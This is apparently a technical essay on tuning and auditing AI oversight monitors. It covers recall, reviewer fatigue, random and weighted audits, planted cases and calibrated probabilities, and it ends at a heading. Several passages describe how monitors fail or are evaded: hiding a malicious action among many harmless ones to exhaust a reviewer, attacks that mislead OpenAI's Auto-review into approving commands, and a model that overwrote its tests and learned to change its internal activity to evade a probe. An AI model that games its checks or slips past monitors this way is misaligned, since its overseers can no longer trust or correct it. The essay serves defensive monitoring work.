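| How strict a setting the wrong match had passed | Lower | Medium | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software's false-match rate | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million |
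| Wrong matches that reviewers accepted | 8.5% | about 10% | 21% |
| Reviewers' d′ | 1.81 | 1.70 | 1.24 |
| Reviewers' c | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.18 |

A positive c here means reluctance to say that two photos show the same person. Reviewers probably kept the same threshold even though c fell, because they saw the pairs in random order without knowing which setting each had passed, and the researchers used the same set of true matches to calculate every column. The greater similarity of the faces alone raised the rate of wrong acceptances, which lowered both d′ and c.

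Stricter settings still left fewer errors overall. Among a million comparisons of different people, a false-match rate of 1 in 1,000 gives 1,000 wrong matches, and a rate of 1 in 100,000 gives 10. At the acceptance rates in the table, about 88 of the 1,000 and 2 of the 10 would get past the reviewers. The actual numbers should be lower, because Edakoth and colleagues picked the most similar pairs in each range. But a designer who assumed that reviewers would catch 91% of wrong matches at every setting would overestimate their contribution at the strict one.

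The systems had similar accuracy, but people could detect some systems' errors more easily than others'. In the strictest range, reviewers' d′ varied from 1.06 to 1.44 between systems. The study used only 39 different pairs of photos, all of high quality, and did not show reviewers the software's decision. Reviewers might do worse with poorer photos or after seeing that decision.

A stricter threshold on an oversight monitor should likewise leave the false alarms that look most like real problems. A more lenient threshold adds bad items with weaker evidence against them. When the example monitor moves from its stricter threshold to the one from balanced training, it flags 34 more bad items a day, and these are subtler than the 63 it already flagged. Reviewers may therefore confirm a smaller share of the 34 than of the 63, even when fully alert.

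### How far can reviewers slip before more flags backfire?

The table shows the example monitor's recall together with that of its reviewers.

| Example monitor (illustration) | Line at 2.67 | Line at 1.5 | Line at 1.13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags a day | 101 | 754 | about 1,370 |
| Monitor recall | 63% | 93% | 97% |
| Precision, which is the base rate reviewers see | 62% | 12% | 7% |
| System recall if reviewers catch 90% | 57% | 84% | 87% |
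| Reviewer recall needed to reach 57% system recall | 90% | 61% | 59% |

If reviewers stayed equally reliable, the system would catch 30 more bad items a day at the most lenient threshold than at the strictest. The most lenient threshold does better only if reviewers still catch over 59% of the bad items that reach them.

The low-prevalence effect alone would probably not lower reviewers' recall below 59%. If their criterion moved by 0.95, as it did when targets fell from 50% to 1% of images, their recall would fall from 90% to 63%. System recall would then be 61%, slightly better than at the strict threshold. The shift should be smaller than 0.95, because a fall in precision from 62% to 7% is a smaller change in the odds.

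The number of flags may do more harm. Reviewers would have to open almost 14 times as many flags, and in Anthropic's study, testers who had already seen 50 or more prompts caught less than a third as many dangerous commands as testers early in a session. If the reviewers' recall fell in proportion, it would drop from 90% to about 26%, and system recall would also be about 26%. Reviewers of flagged items may stay more reliable than people approving every command, since a flag is a warning. But nurses respond more slowly after many needless alarms, which suggests that reviewers would still lose some reliability.

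The best argument for including reviewer time in a monitor's objective is that every flag may make reviewers slightly less reliable. If so, the harm done by a flag grows with the harm of a miss. That gives a developer reason not to set C_verification close to zero, even though a few minutes of checking are trivial beside a destroyed database.

Moving from the strictest threshold to the most lenient stops being worthwhile if reviewer recall falls by more than one percentage point for every 40 extra flags. At that rate, one more flag at the strictest threshold lowers recall enough to lose about 0.016 catches a day. With C_saved at 10, this is a loss of 0.16 units, much less than the 1 unit for checking the flag. With C_saved at 1,000, the loss is 16 units, so when misses are catastrophic, reduced attention can matter far more than the reviewer's time.

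### Tuning the monitor and the reviewer together

In *Systems with Human Monitors*, Sorkin and Woods (1985) used signal detection theory to analyse cockpits, power plants and automated factories, where an alarm alerts an operator who then examines the data. They showed that the best alarm threshold for the alarm and operator together depends on how the operator responds to alarms and how much other work the operator has. Designers usually set the threshold to best balance the alarm's own hits and false alarms, which does not give the best joint performance. Adjusting the threshold to the operator's workload can bring large gains. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences*, a later study of aircraft conflict alerts, credits Sorkin and Woods with the first detailed analysis of such teams.

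They model the alarm and the operator as partly correlated, meaning that both tend to make errors on the same items. Anthropic's counts show a similar correlation, even though the testers never saw the monitor's verdicts. Testers rejected 15% of the commands that the monitor blocked (137 of 937), but only 5% of those it allowed (6 of 116). The commands that the monitor missed also seem to have been harder for people to recognise as dangerous.

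The number of commands the system stops therefore depends heavily on how a company combines the two detectors. If the system had stopped a command whenever either the monitor or the tester objected, it would have stopped 943 of the 1,053, only 6 more than the monitor alone. If it had required both to object, it would have stopped 137, or 13%. Testers who knew that a monitor had flagged a command would probably have rejected more, but a careless reviewer who can overrule a good monitor can still let through most of the commands it flags.

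Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who becomes less reliable with each item. The simulation used 125 actions by coding agents, which Turan had labelled by hand. A language model gave each action a risk score from 0 to 100, and the system sent actions above a chosen score to the reviewer. After ℓ reviews, the chance that the reviewer would catch a dangerous action was

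r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

C is the reviewer's capacity, the number of items they can review before their reliability starts to fall. Each review beyond C lowers their chance of catching a dangerous action by two percentage points, to a minimum of 20%.

| Reviewer's capacity C | Best share of actions to send for review | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if the reviewer sees everything |
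|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

At every capacity, sending everything to the reviewer let more danger through than sending about two thirds. But Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than fitting it to data from real reviewers, and says the result follows from it. The simulated reviewer also starts out perfect, while Anthropic's testers caught only about 17% of dangerous commands early on. About two thirds of Turan's actions needed approval or blocking, far more than in ordinary use, so the best shares in the table would not suit a real agent.

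The same curve gives a rough estimate of how many more reviewers a lenient threshold would require. Suppose the example monitor has one reviewer, who can check 100 flags a day before tiring. At the strict threshold, the reviewer would catch all 63 flagged bad items. At the most lenient threshold, the reviewer would face about 1,370 flags and catch about 26 of the 97 bad ones. Ten reviewers sharing those flags would catch about 87. If the assumed curve is right, the company would need nine more reviewers to catch 24 more bad items a day than one reviewer catches at the strict threshold.

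Turan's simulation also shows how an attacker could exploit a tired reviewer by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. With a capacity of 25 and a policy that sent 88% of routine actions for review, the attack succeeded 40% of the time after 50 harmless actions. A policy that sent only 26% for review kept the reviewer fresh until the attacker had added about 100 harmless actions. The attack then began to work against this policy too, and by about 250 harmless actions it succeeded as often as against the first.

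## Why lost recall goes unnoticed, and how it can be measured

To calculate a monitor's recall, a team has to know how many bad items the monitor missed. Reviewers normally open only what the monitor flags, so nobody has that number. The figures the team does have can all improve while recall falls.

### What a team sees each day

Most teams can track how many items their monitor flags, what share of the flags reviewers confirm, how often the overseen system's actions go ahead, and how many people complain. Suppose the example monitor's threshold rises from 2.67 to 2.92, as it might after developers retrain it on reviewers' verdicts. Ten more bad items then get through each day, but there are fewer flags and reviewers confirm a larger share of them. The share of items that pass rises from 99.0% to 99.3%, and false alarms drop from 38 to 17 a day, so people have less to complain about.

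Flags can also become rarer because the overseen system makes fewer mistakes, or because its mistakes become harder to recognise.

| Example monitor (illustration), 10,000 items a day | Before | Stricter threshold | Fewer mistakes | Subtler mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags | 101 | 71 | 71 | 71 |
| Precision | 62% | 75% | 46% | 46% |
| Bad items | 100 | 100 | 52 | 100 |
| Recall | 63% | 53% | 63% | 33% |
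| Bad items missed | 37 | 47 | 19 | 67 |

Precision rises when the monitor becomes stricter about what it flags, but falls when the overseen system improves. A team that judged the monitor by precision would therefore welcome the stricter threshold and worry when the system improved.

A team can detect a stricter threshold by running the monitor every month on the same labelled items. If its verdicts on those items stay the same, any change in the number of flags must come from the traffic. The test can't show whether the traffic contains fewer mistakes or just subtler ones, because both produce the same flags and precision. To find out, the team has to check a sample of all the traffic, including items the monitor passed.

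Pinterest does this for the content on its platform. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a daily estimate of the share of views that go to content violating a given policy. Each day, the system draws a random sample, and a language model labels it. Risk scores from Pinterest's enforcement models make suspicious content more likely to be sampled, but they do not determine the labels, and the estimate corrects for the uneven sampling. The estimate therefore stays comparable when Pinterest changes its enforcement thresholds. If Pinterest removed less content and the share of violating views also fell, users would probably be posting fewer violations, but if the share rose, enforcement would be missing more.

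### Auto-review: real traffic for usability, synthetic cases for safety

OpenAI's Auto-review monitor approves or denies requests by its coding agent, Codex, to act outside the sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues measured the monitor's usability on real requests that users had approved, from a sample of internal sessions in March 2026. Auto-review approved 99.1% of these requests. They measured its safety on other data, much of it synthetic, because OpenAI's internal traffic contains too few dangerous actions. The monitor denied 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions, such as unintended data transfers and irreversible operations.

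This split is hard to avoid. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, somebody would have to label 100,000 real requests to find 100 dangerous ones. Even then, if the monitor denied 90 of those, its true recall could still be anywhere from about 83% to 94%. Synthetic requests would be a poor test of usability, since the false-positive rate depends on what developers ordinarily ask their agents to do.

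Anthropic did collect real overeager actions for its Claude Code monitor, but only the 52 described earlier. Each one required Claude to attempt something dangerous in a real session and somebody to capture and label it, as Anthropic explains. With so few cases, the miss rate of 17%, or 9 of the 52, is uncertain. A standard 95% interval for a proportion p measured on n cases, the Wilson interval, is

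[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

with z at 1.96. For 9 misses out of 52, this gives the range of 9% to 30% mentioned earlier. Narrowing it to about three points either side would take roughly 600 cases. The same monitor missed a much smaller share of synthetic data leaks, which suggests that synthetic cases can flatter a monitor, although the two test sets also contain different kinds of action.

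OpenAI's approval rate is almost useless as a sign of lost recall. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous and the monitor denies 0.9% of harmless requests, a fall in recall from 90% to 50% would raise the approval rate only from 99.01% to 99.05%. The usability test also uses the user's approval as the correct answer, so when a user has carelessly approved something harmful, it counts a denial as friction and an approval as a success.

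The recall figure depends on which dangers the test includes and what counts as dangerous. When planted text had hijacked the agent, the monitor caught 99.3% of attempts to run malicious code, steal secrets or upload data. When Trębacz and colleagues added other categories, such as destructive deletions and data tampering, recall fell to 90.2%. They explain that the monitor allowed most of the missed cases because they were not serious enough, and that researchers often agreed with its decisions. If so, some of the drop reflects a disagreement about labels. Nobody knows how closely the mix of test cases resembles the dangerous actions that Codex attempts in real use.

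Both figures also cover only the requests that reach the monitor. Auto-review does not check actions inside the sandbox, and users can write rules that let some commands run outside the sandbox without review. Before Auto-review, OpenAI found that a sizable minority of its internal users allowed every command beginning with "python". A monitor with 90.3% recall would stop only 72% of all dangerous actions if a fifth of them bypassed it.

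In production, OpenAI tracks how often the agent asks for permission, how often the Auto-review monitor approves or denies, how much delay it adds, how often users override it, and which commands it frequently flags. None of these metrics measures misses. People and AI systems that attacked Auto-review found ways to mislead it into approving commands. These attacks show that misses are possible and what some of them look like, but not how common they are in ordinary traffic.

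### Checking a random sample of what the monitor passed

The most direct way to estimate recall is to check randomly chosen items that the monitor passed. If a share m of those items is bad, the chance that n checks find at least one bad item is

1 − (1 − m)ⁿ

If one in every 1,000 passed items is a missed case, a team would need to check about 3,000 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. A team that checked only 300 would have a 74% chance of finding none.

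The example monitor has more misses, with 37 among its 9,900 passed items. Checking 100 passed items a day would find about 11 misses in a month. That result, from 3,000 checks, is compatible with a recall from about 49% to 78%. The estimate is precise enough to reveal a collapse in recall, but not the fall from 63% to 53% that a stricter threshold caused.

A clean audit is even less informative when bad items are rare. If 0.1% of items are bad and the threshold has risen to match, the monitor catches 3.3 bad items a day on average and misses 6.7. Finding no misses in 3,000 checks would still be consistent with up to 10 misses a day, so recall could be as low as 25%.

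*Who Is the Regression About?* (Farahat, 2026) gives an example of how much a check of flagged items can overlook. A language model with 7 billion parameters read 35,618 LinkedIn job postings and labelled those that offered remote work. Compared with the employers' own entries, it wrongly labelled about 300 postings as remote and missed about 2,600, or 55% of the remote jobs. Most of the 300 were remote according to their text, so anyone who checked only the flagged postings would have found the label very precise and would not have seen the missed jobs.

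Among comparable postings, the remote jobs the model missed also paid about 8% more than those it caught. The model tended to catch jobs that mentioned remote work at the top of a short posting and miss those that mentioned it once in a long one, and longer postings were for better-paid jobs. A monitor that reads long records of an agent's work could have a similar weakness. An audit of passed items can reveal such a pattern because it gives the team misses to read as well as a count.

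Farahat also tested whether knowing the salary affected the audit. When a person could see the salary, their decisions about which jobs were remote varied with pay about three times as steeply as when it was hidden, although the difference was not conclusive. A monitor's verdict could influence its auditors in the same way. Mixing flagged and passed items and hiding the verdicts would reduce that risk.

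### Checking likely misses more often

If a monitor gives each item a score, auditors can find misses with less work. Items just below the threshold are much more likely to be bad than items far below it, so auditors can check them more often and correct for the uneven sampling afterwards.

Pinterest uses this method in PinSieve, a system that screens content for a particular kind of low quality. Gao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *PINSIEVE*, explain that simpler models handle the easy cases and a small model that reads images and text scores the rest. Items below a threshold pass automatically, and the others go to human reviewers. The system records the probability q with which each passed item enters the audit. A bad item found with probability q then stands for 1/q bad items:

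estimated miss rate = (sum of 1/q over bad items found among passed items) / (sum of 1/q over all bad items found)

Reviewers see every flagged item by default, so q is 1 for those. Recall is one minus the miss rate.

In the example monitor, about 650 passed items a day score between 1.5 and the threshold of 2.67, and 30 of them are bad. The remaining 9,250 include 7 bad ones. Suppose auditors check 5% of the first group and 0.7% of the second, or about 97 items a day. In a month, they might find 45 misses in the first group, each representing 20 misses, and one in the second, representing 143. That gives an estimated 1,043 misses against about 1,890 catches, or a recall of 64%, close to the true 63%. A purely random audit would need about 2.4 times as many checks to be equally accurate.

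The rare bad items found far below the threshold still cause most of the uncertainty. If the auditors had found none, the estimate would have been 68%, and if they had found two, it would have been 61%. Farahat had the same problem with the largest group of unflagged postings, where each posting read could represent 300. If auditors skipped the low scores, the estimate would leave out every bad item that the monitor scored as very likely harmless.

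PinSieve's audit helped Pinterest interpret a large drop in flags. The new model passed 42.0% of items automatically, compared with 20.5% for the model it replaced. Reviewers' productivity rose by 25.7%, and costs fell by 16.2%. The estimated miss rate also fell slightly. A laxer threshold for passing items could have produced the same savings, but it would have raised the miss rate, so the new model must have been better at telling good items from bad. The miss rate leaves out any bad items that the simpler models passed, because those items never reach this model.

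Gao and colleagues also used the weighted estimate to compare ways of retraining on six months of past data. They measured the miss rate, the share of bad items the model would miss if the lowest-scoring half of all items passed automatically. Without retraining, the miss rate averaged 21.7%. Retraining on a representative random sample of past labels reduced it to 17.7%. Adding uncertain and recent cases, within limits that kept the data close to normal traffic, reduced it to 13.3%. But in a test on the final month, retraining on the model's own past errors raised the miss rate to 72%, compared with 16% for the random sample. Gao and colleagues attribute this to distorted labels, since the known errors come mostly from items that people happened to review.

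*Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) uses a related method to estimate a classifier's overall error rate with few labels. That rate, like overall accuracy, is a poor substitute for recall when bad items are rare.

### When the auditors are wrong

Audits rely on people or models who also make mistakes. Dobi and colleagues calculate the effect. If a share θ of items is truly bad, and the auditor recognises a share r of the bad items and wrongly calls a share f of the harmless ones bad, the audit will report

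r × θ + f × (1 − θ)

When the true violation rate θ and the auditor's false-positive rate f are both 0.1%, about half of the apparent violations are false. Missing 10% of violations lowers the estimated rate by only a tenth, so when violations are rare, even a tiny false-positive rate distorts the estimate more than these misses do.

Suppose auditors of the example monitor find every miss but also label 0.4% of the harmless items as bad. They would report 76 misses a day instead of 37, and recall would appear to be 45% instead of 63%. The opposite error is also likely, because people who check items that are nearly all harmless tend to overlook the bad ones. Auditors who found only half of the misses would put recall at 77%.

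A team that knows r and f from items with reliable labels can correct the estimate by subtracting f from the reported rate and dividing the result by r − f. Pinterest makes this correction when f reaches about a tenth of the measured rate. When the measured rate jumps, the company relabels the same sample and sends the items that most influence the estimate to experts before accepting the change as real.

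### Planted cases

Teams can plant bad items instead of searching for rare real ones. Airports in many countries do this with threat image projection, which inserts a picture of a weapon or explosive into the X-ray image of a traveller's bag. A screener who reports it learns immediately that it was a test. In the United States, screeners whose monthly results fall below a standard must take remedial training. The results are classified, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*.

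Planted cases give a more precise estimate of recall from fewer checks. With 500 of them, a team could measure a recall of 63% to within about four percentage points, whereas 3,000 random checks left a range of nearly 30 points. But the estimate applies only to the kinds of case the team thought to plant.

Planting cases to measure human reviewers' recall also changes that recall. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, students searched for a letter T among shapes resembling an L. The T appeared in 10% of ordinary trials. The researchers then scattered 50 extra trials through the task, each containing a T and followed by feedback. The students found more of the Ts in the ordinary trials, and their false alarms stayed rare.

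The benefit was limited to targets similar to the planted ones. In a second experiment, people looked for either a T or an O, and the researchers varied how often each appeared in the planted trials. The more often a letter appeared there, the more its detection improved in the ordinary trials. When only one letter was planted, detection of the other did not improve. In a third experiment, eye tracking showed that people looked first at shapes resembling the letter planted most often, which may explain the difference.

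These were simple letters chosen to have no features in common, and weapons or dangerous commands may be more alike. Even so, a company that planted only attempts to steal passwords could make its reviewers better at spotting them without learning how often they overlook a deleted backup. If it reported recall on the planted cases as the reviewers' overall recall, the figure would be too high.

Planted cases do not change an AI monitor's behavior unless they enter its training data, so a fixed set of them is a good way to detect a change in the monitor's threshold. However, they give a good estimate of recall in real use only if they closely resemble real cases.

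### Incident reports and silent alerts

Incident reports require no extra resources and concern real harm, but they arrive late and leave out most misses. If people traced one in ten of the example monitor's misses, they would find about 4 a day, compared with 63 catches. A team that assumed those 4 were all the misses would estimate recall at 94%. Dobi and colleagues found that confirmed user reports on Pinterest correlated only weakly with measured violations. Users do not report content they were looking for, and rare violations produce too few reports to analyse. A developer who is glad that an agent bypassed a restriction also has no reason to report it.

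Missing alerts in hospital software can go unreported for a long time. *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (Wright, Hickman and colleagues, 2016) examines four failures at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, in software that reminds doctors about tests and treatments. Alerts failed to appear in two cases, and the software produced too many in the other two.

One reminder told doctors to order a thyroid test if a patient had taken amiodarone, a heart drug that can damage the thyroid, for at least a year without a recent test. In November 2009, the drug's internal code changed from 40 to 7099, but nobody updated the reminder. Patients already on the drug kept the old code, so their reminders continued. New patients had to take the drug for a year before a reminder was due, so at first the error had no visible effect. Then the number of reminders slowly declined as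 new patients replaced old ones. One of the researchers discovered the fault by chance in February 2013 while demonstrating the software. By then, an estimated 9,774 reminders had failed to appear.

The researchers then plotted the daily counts of all 201 active alerts. A reminder to test two-year-olds for lead had stopped for 850 days, although state law requires regular testing. Somebody had apparently added conditions about gender and smoking to the rule by mistake, which kept it from producing alerts. Reminders for children of other ages kept working. An estimated 176,708 alerts were missed, but this affected far fewer children, because the same child could trigger the alert many times.

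By contrast, users quickly reported surplus alerts. In one case, after a software upgrade, the system suggested mammograms and cholesterol tests for a healthy two-month-old boy, among many other errors. Many users reported the problem at once, and the hospital fixed it within days. In the other case, a faulty drug database made the software recommend drugs such as aspirin to patients who were already taking one. Users complained almost immediately, but the repair took 19 days.

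Wright and colleagues also surveyed a non-representative sample of 29 hospital informatics chiefs, 27 of whom had experienced such malfunctions. User reports had revealed malfunctions at 24 of the hospitals, and reviews of the software's performance at only 6. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) later described nine more malfunctions at various healthcare organisations, again including both missing and surplus alerts.

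The Boston reminders failed because of faulty rules rather than a changed threshold, but counting alerts over time would help detect changes in a monitor's threshold too, with the same weakness. The count would quickly expose a monitor that stopped flagging altogether. A threshold that rose slightly with each retraining would instead reduce alerts gradually, like the decline in the amiodarone reminder that nobody questioned for about two years.

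The demonstration that exposed the amiodarone fault was in effect a test with planted cases, because it used invented patients who should have triggered the reminder. If the hospital had created those patients before November 2009, their records would have contained the old code and the reminder would have appeared. Planted cases for an AI monitor can go out of date in the same way when the agent it oversees starts using new tools or making new kinds of mistakes.

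## Ways to make the threshold an explicit choice

A team that has measured a monitor's recall still has to decide what that recall should be. It can make that decision explicitly through how it trains the monitor, the task it assigns, the error rates it sets, or the approval it requires before a release.

### Train for honest probabilities and set the cutoff afterwards

If a monitor reports the probability that an item is bad, its developers can choose the cutoff separately and change it without retraining. When the cost of checking a flag from the example monitor rises from 1 to 3, they only have to raise the cutoff from 0.25 to 0.42.

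This works only if the probabilities are accurate, and asking a model for them is not enough. In *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor*, Theron (2026) had four open models state their confidence after each step of a maths problem. At the first wrong step, their average confidence was still between 95% and 99.9%. The stated confidence distinguished wrong steps from correct ones little better than chance.

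Rewarding correct verdicts makes overconfidence worse. *SanSi* (2026) explains that if a correct verdict earns 1 point and a wrong one earns nothing, the model maximizes its expected reward by putting all its probability on the more likely verdict. When an item is 70% likely to be bad, the model then gives a probability close to 100%.

A proper scoring rule is a formula whose expected value is best when the stated probability equals the true one. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability q and the outcome, which is 1 for a bad item and 0 for a benign one. Lower scores are better. If the true probability is p, the expected score is

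p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

Only the first term depends on q, and it is zero when q equals p. For the item that is 70% likely to be bad, stating 0.7 gives an expected score of 0.21, and stating 1 gives 0.30.

The Brier score weights all cutoffs equally. It is twice the average penalty for the monitor's errors over all cutoffs t from 0 to 1, where the penalty is 1 − t for a miss and t for a false alarm. So even if a monitor gives only yes-or-no verdicts, its score can be estimated by asking for each verdict at a random cutoff. *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (2026) tested such estimates on four language models and two datasets, and the typical error was below 0.007.

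In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani and colleagues (2025) trained language models with a reward of 1 for a correct answer minus the Brier score of the model's stated confidence. If the model honestly reports its probability p of being correct, its expected reward is p², which still rises with accuracy. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) warns against replacing the Brier score with the logarithmic score, which is also proper but has no upper limit. An honest attempt with a 50% chance of success would then have an expected reward of −0.19, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence would get 0. A monitor that reports only a probability has no separate answer that it could deliberately get wrong.

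In *SanSi*, a reward based on the Brier score gave a lower calibration error than supervised training in all three runs (0.064 to 0.093, compared with 0.079 to 0.100). Accuracy was about 72% with both methods. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) recommends training directly on the scoring rule when the true labels are known, because reinforcement learning reaches the same optimum with more noise. Reinforcement learning is useful when developers learn only the outcome of the action the model took.

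Good calibration in training may not carry over to a new task. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) therefore treats three claims as needing separate evidence: that training rewards calibration, that the model is calibrated on held-out data, and that it is calibrated in deployment. *Just Ask Jev* (Guo, Deng et al., 2026) tested Jev, a commercial model trained to give calibrated probabilities, on ten kinds of AI misbehaviour. On the median benchmark, Jev gave a random failure a higher probability than a random non-failure 89% of the time. But its average probability did not match each benchmark's base rate, so its median calibration error was 0.168, compared with about 0.074 from sampling noise alone. Choosing the cutoff from ten labelled items helped on benchmarks where Jev had flagged too rarely.

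Rare events make calibration slow to verify. Each day, the example monitor gives only about 27 of its 10,000 items a probability between 20% and 30%. Confirming that a quarter of the items in this range are bad, to within three percentage points, would take about 800 labels, or a month of traffic. More than half of the items in this range fall below the 0.25 cutoff, so reviewers would not normally open them.

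### State the cutoff in the task

Kalai and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that most tests teach language models to guess, because a wrong answer scores no worse than "I don't know". They propose stating a confidence target t in each question. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t). If the model's answer has a probability q of being correct, the expected score for answering is

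q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t) = (q − t)/(1 − t)

Answering raises the expected score only if q, the probability that the answer is correct, is above the target t. The penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point for a target of 0.5, 3 points for 0.75 and 9 points for 0.9.

The same scoring works for a monitor if flagging an item replaces answering and passing it replaces "I don't know". The target t is then p*. For the example monitor, p* is 0.25, so a false alarm loses a third of a point for each point a hit gains. This is the same ratio as in its original payoffs, where a hit gains 9 units and a false alarm loses 3. A vaguer instruction to flag only when confident would suggest a much higher cutoff.

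Kalai and colleagues write that the ideal penalty would reflect real harms, but they consider this impractical because harms differ between applications and users. A company that runs a monitor for one purpose needs to consider only the harms that arise in that use.

Models do not automatically learn to follow a stated target. In an earlier experiment by Wu and colleagues, a model trained with these penalties made about as many errors at every target. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traced this failure to the training method, which samples several answers to each question, subtracts their average reward from each reward and divides the result by the standard deviation. This removes the effect of the penalty's size. If half the answers are right and half are wrong, rewards of 1 and −9 become 1 and −1, the same values that rewards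 of 1 and −1 produce.

A monitor trained this way would be especially vulnerable because all the sampled verdicts concern the same item and can earn only two different rewards: 1 and 0 for a bad item, or 0 and the penalty for a benign one. The division would remove the penalty's size from every comparison and push the monitor towards a cutoff of 0.5, regardless of the cutoff its developers had specified. The example monitor's recall would be 49% instead of 63%.

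He and colleagues removed the division and scaled down the rewards at high targets, where the penalties would otherwise dominate training. As the target rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the share of questions their 4-billion-parameter model declined rose from 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 68% to 81%. The stated target now changed the model's behaviour, but accuracy at the highest target was still nine points below that target.

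### Fix one error rate and optimise the other

A team that cannot agree on how to weigh missed detections against false alarms can use a Neyman–Pearson cutoff, which fixes one error rate and makes the other as low as possible. Most developers fix the false-positive rate because they can set it using only benign items, which are plentiful, and because it keeps the number of false alarms predictable.

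Fixing recall instead requires enough labelled bad items, and the workload can change. But it has an advantage if the monitor gets worse, such as when a new version of the overseen system makes subtler mistakes that lower the example monitor's d′ from 3 to 2.5.

| Example monitor (illustration) | Before, d′ of 3 | d′ of 2.5, false-positive rate fixed | d′ of 2.5, recall fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 63% | 43% | 63% |
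| False alarms a day | 38 | 38 | 149 |
| Bad items missed a day | 37 | 57 | 37 |

If the team keeps the false-positive rate fixed while the oversight model gets worse at detection, the model will miss more, and nobody will see those misses. Keeping recall fixed instead leads to more false alarms, which reviewers will complain about. To keep recall fixed, the team has to re-estimate it regularly, for example by auditing items the model passed.

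A cutoff that gives one error rate on one dataset can give a very different rate on another. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) used monitors to penalise a small model during training when it cheated, for example by overwriting the tests that checked its code. One monitor was a probe that read the model's internal activity. They set its cutoff on other datasets to give false-positive rates of 1%, 5% and 10%, then measured the rates on the coding task. The d′ and c values below are calculated from the rates measured on the coding task.

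| Intended false-positive rate | Actual false-positive rate | Recall | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.8% | 13% | 1.28 | 1.77 |
| 5% | 9.6% | 51% | 1.33 | 0.64 |
| 10% | 39.7% | 88% | 1.44 | −0.46 |

The probe's ability was similar at all three settings. But raising the intended rate from 5% to 10% quadrupled the actual rate, so a developer who relied on the intended rate would have misjudged the effect of the change.

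Penalties from a low-recall monitor failed to stop the cheating. To stop it, Wong and colleagues recommend high recall, even with many false alarms. In a medical chat task where the model learned to agree with patients' wrong guesses, they lowered the probe's cutoff, which raised recall from 18% to 75% and the false-positive rate from 10% to 48%. They also used easier training problems and discarded flagged answers instead of penalising them. Together, these changes cut wrongful agreement by 22 percentage points compared with no monitor, while performance fell by about one point. With stronger penalties, the model learned to evade the probe by changing its internal activity.

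Neither error rate shows whether acting on a flag does more good than harm. Theron calculated this for a system that inserts a note of low confidence after a flagged step, so that the model reconsiders. If the note raises the success rate by Δ_error after a wrong step and lowers it by Δ_sound after a sound one, the monitor's precision must exceed

Δ_sound / (Δ_error + Δ_sound)

The break-even precision has the same form as p*. When the models were also told to recheck their work at low confidence, it was 20.5% for Phi-4 and 81.4% for Mistral 7B. Phi-4 gained 35 points after wrong steps and lost about 9 after sound ones, though the loss was not statistically significant. Mistral gained only 2.5 points and lost 11. The same monitor could therefore help one model and harm another.

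Because precision is an average over all flags, it is better to apply the break-even figure as a cutoff for each flag.

Some teams set a minimum precision instead. *Do Schwartz Higher-Order Values Help Sentence-Level Human Value Detection?* (2026) chose cutoffs that maximised recall while keeping precision at 40% or higher. Recall then depends on the base rate. At that minimum precision, the example monitor could reach 77% recall when 1% of items are bad, but only 41% when 0.1% are.

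### Set costs by severity

Using a single cutoff means treating a misplaced comma and a deleted database as equally worth catching. Medical researchers have estimated error costs for individual diseases. *Adjusting Inferential Thresholds to Reflect Non-Epistemic Values* (Kaivanto and Steel, 2019) describes a 1991 analysis of lead poisoning in which a missed case cost $6,159 and a detected one $4,361, so detection saved $1,798. A false alarm cost $105 more than a correct negative result, which gives a p* of 5.5%. For tuberculosis, a 1971 estimate put the cost of a false alarm at 1/400 of the benefit of detection, which gives a p* of 0.25%.

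Developers can often judge the stakes from the action itself, before they know whether it is bad. Suppose 500 of the example monitor's 10,000 daily items are commands that could destroy important data, and 1% of them are bad, the same rate as in the rest of the traffic. Suppose also that C_saved is 1,000 for these commands and 10 for everything else.

| Example monitor (illustration) | One cutoff, all costs at 10 | One cutoff, average cost | Separate cutoffs |
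|---|---|---|---|
| Cutoff probability p* | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.003 for dangerous commands, 0.25 for the rest |
| Recall on dangerous commands | 63% | 83% | 97% |
| Recall on the rest | 63% | 83% | 63% |
| False alarms a day | 38 | 204 | 104 |

Separate cutoffs catch more of the serious cases than an average cost does, with half as many false alarms.

If the stakes are not obvious from the type of action, the monitor can estimate the probability of each kind of harm. An item with a 5% chance of a minor fault and a 1% chance of a disaster has an expected C_saved of 0.05 × 10 + 0.01 × 1,000, or 10.5. The expected cost of flagging it is only about 2.9, so the monitor should flag it even though it is 94% likely to be harmless. The extra questions need not require extra calls, since Jev can answer dozens about the same item in one call.

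This approach fails if the monitor judges severity as badly as Greptile's did. An agent's command may also look routine but destroy something valuable. The most serious category tends to have the fewest known cases, so the monitor's recall is hardest to measure there.

### Report d′ and c with every release

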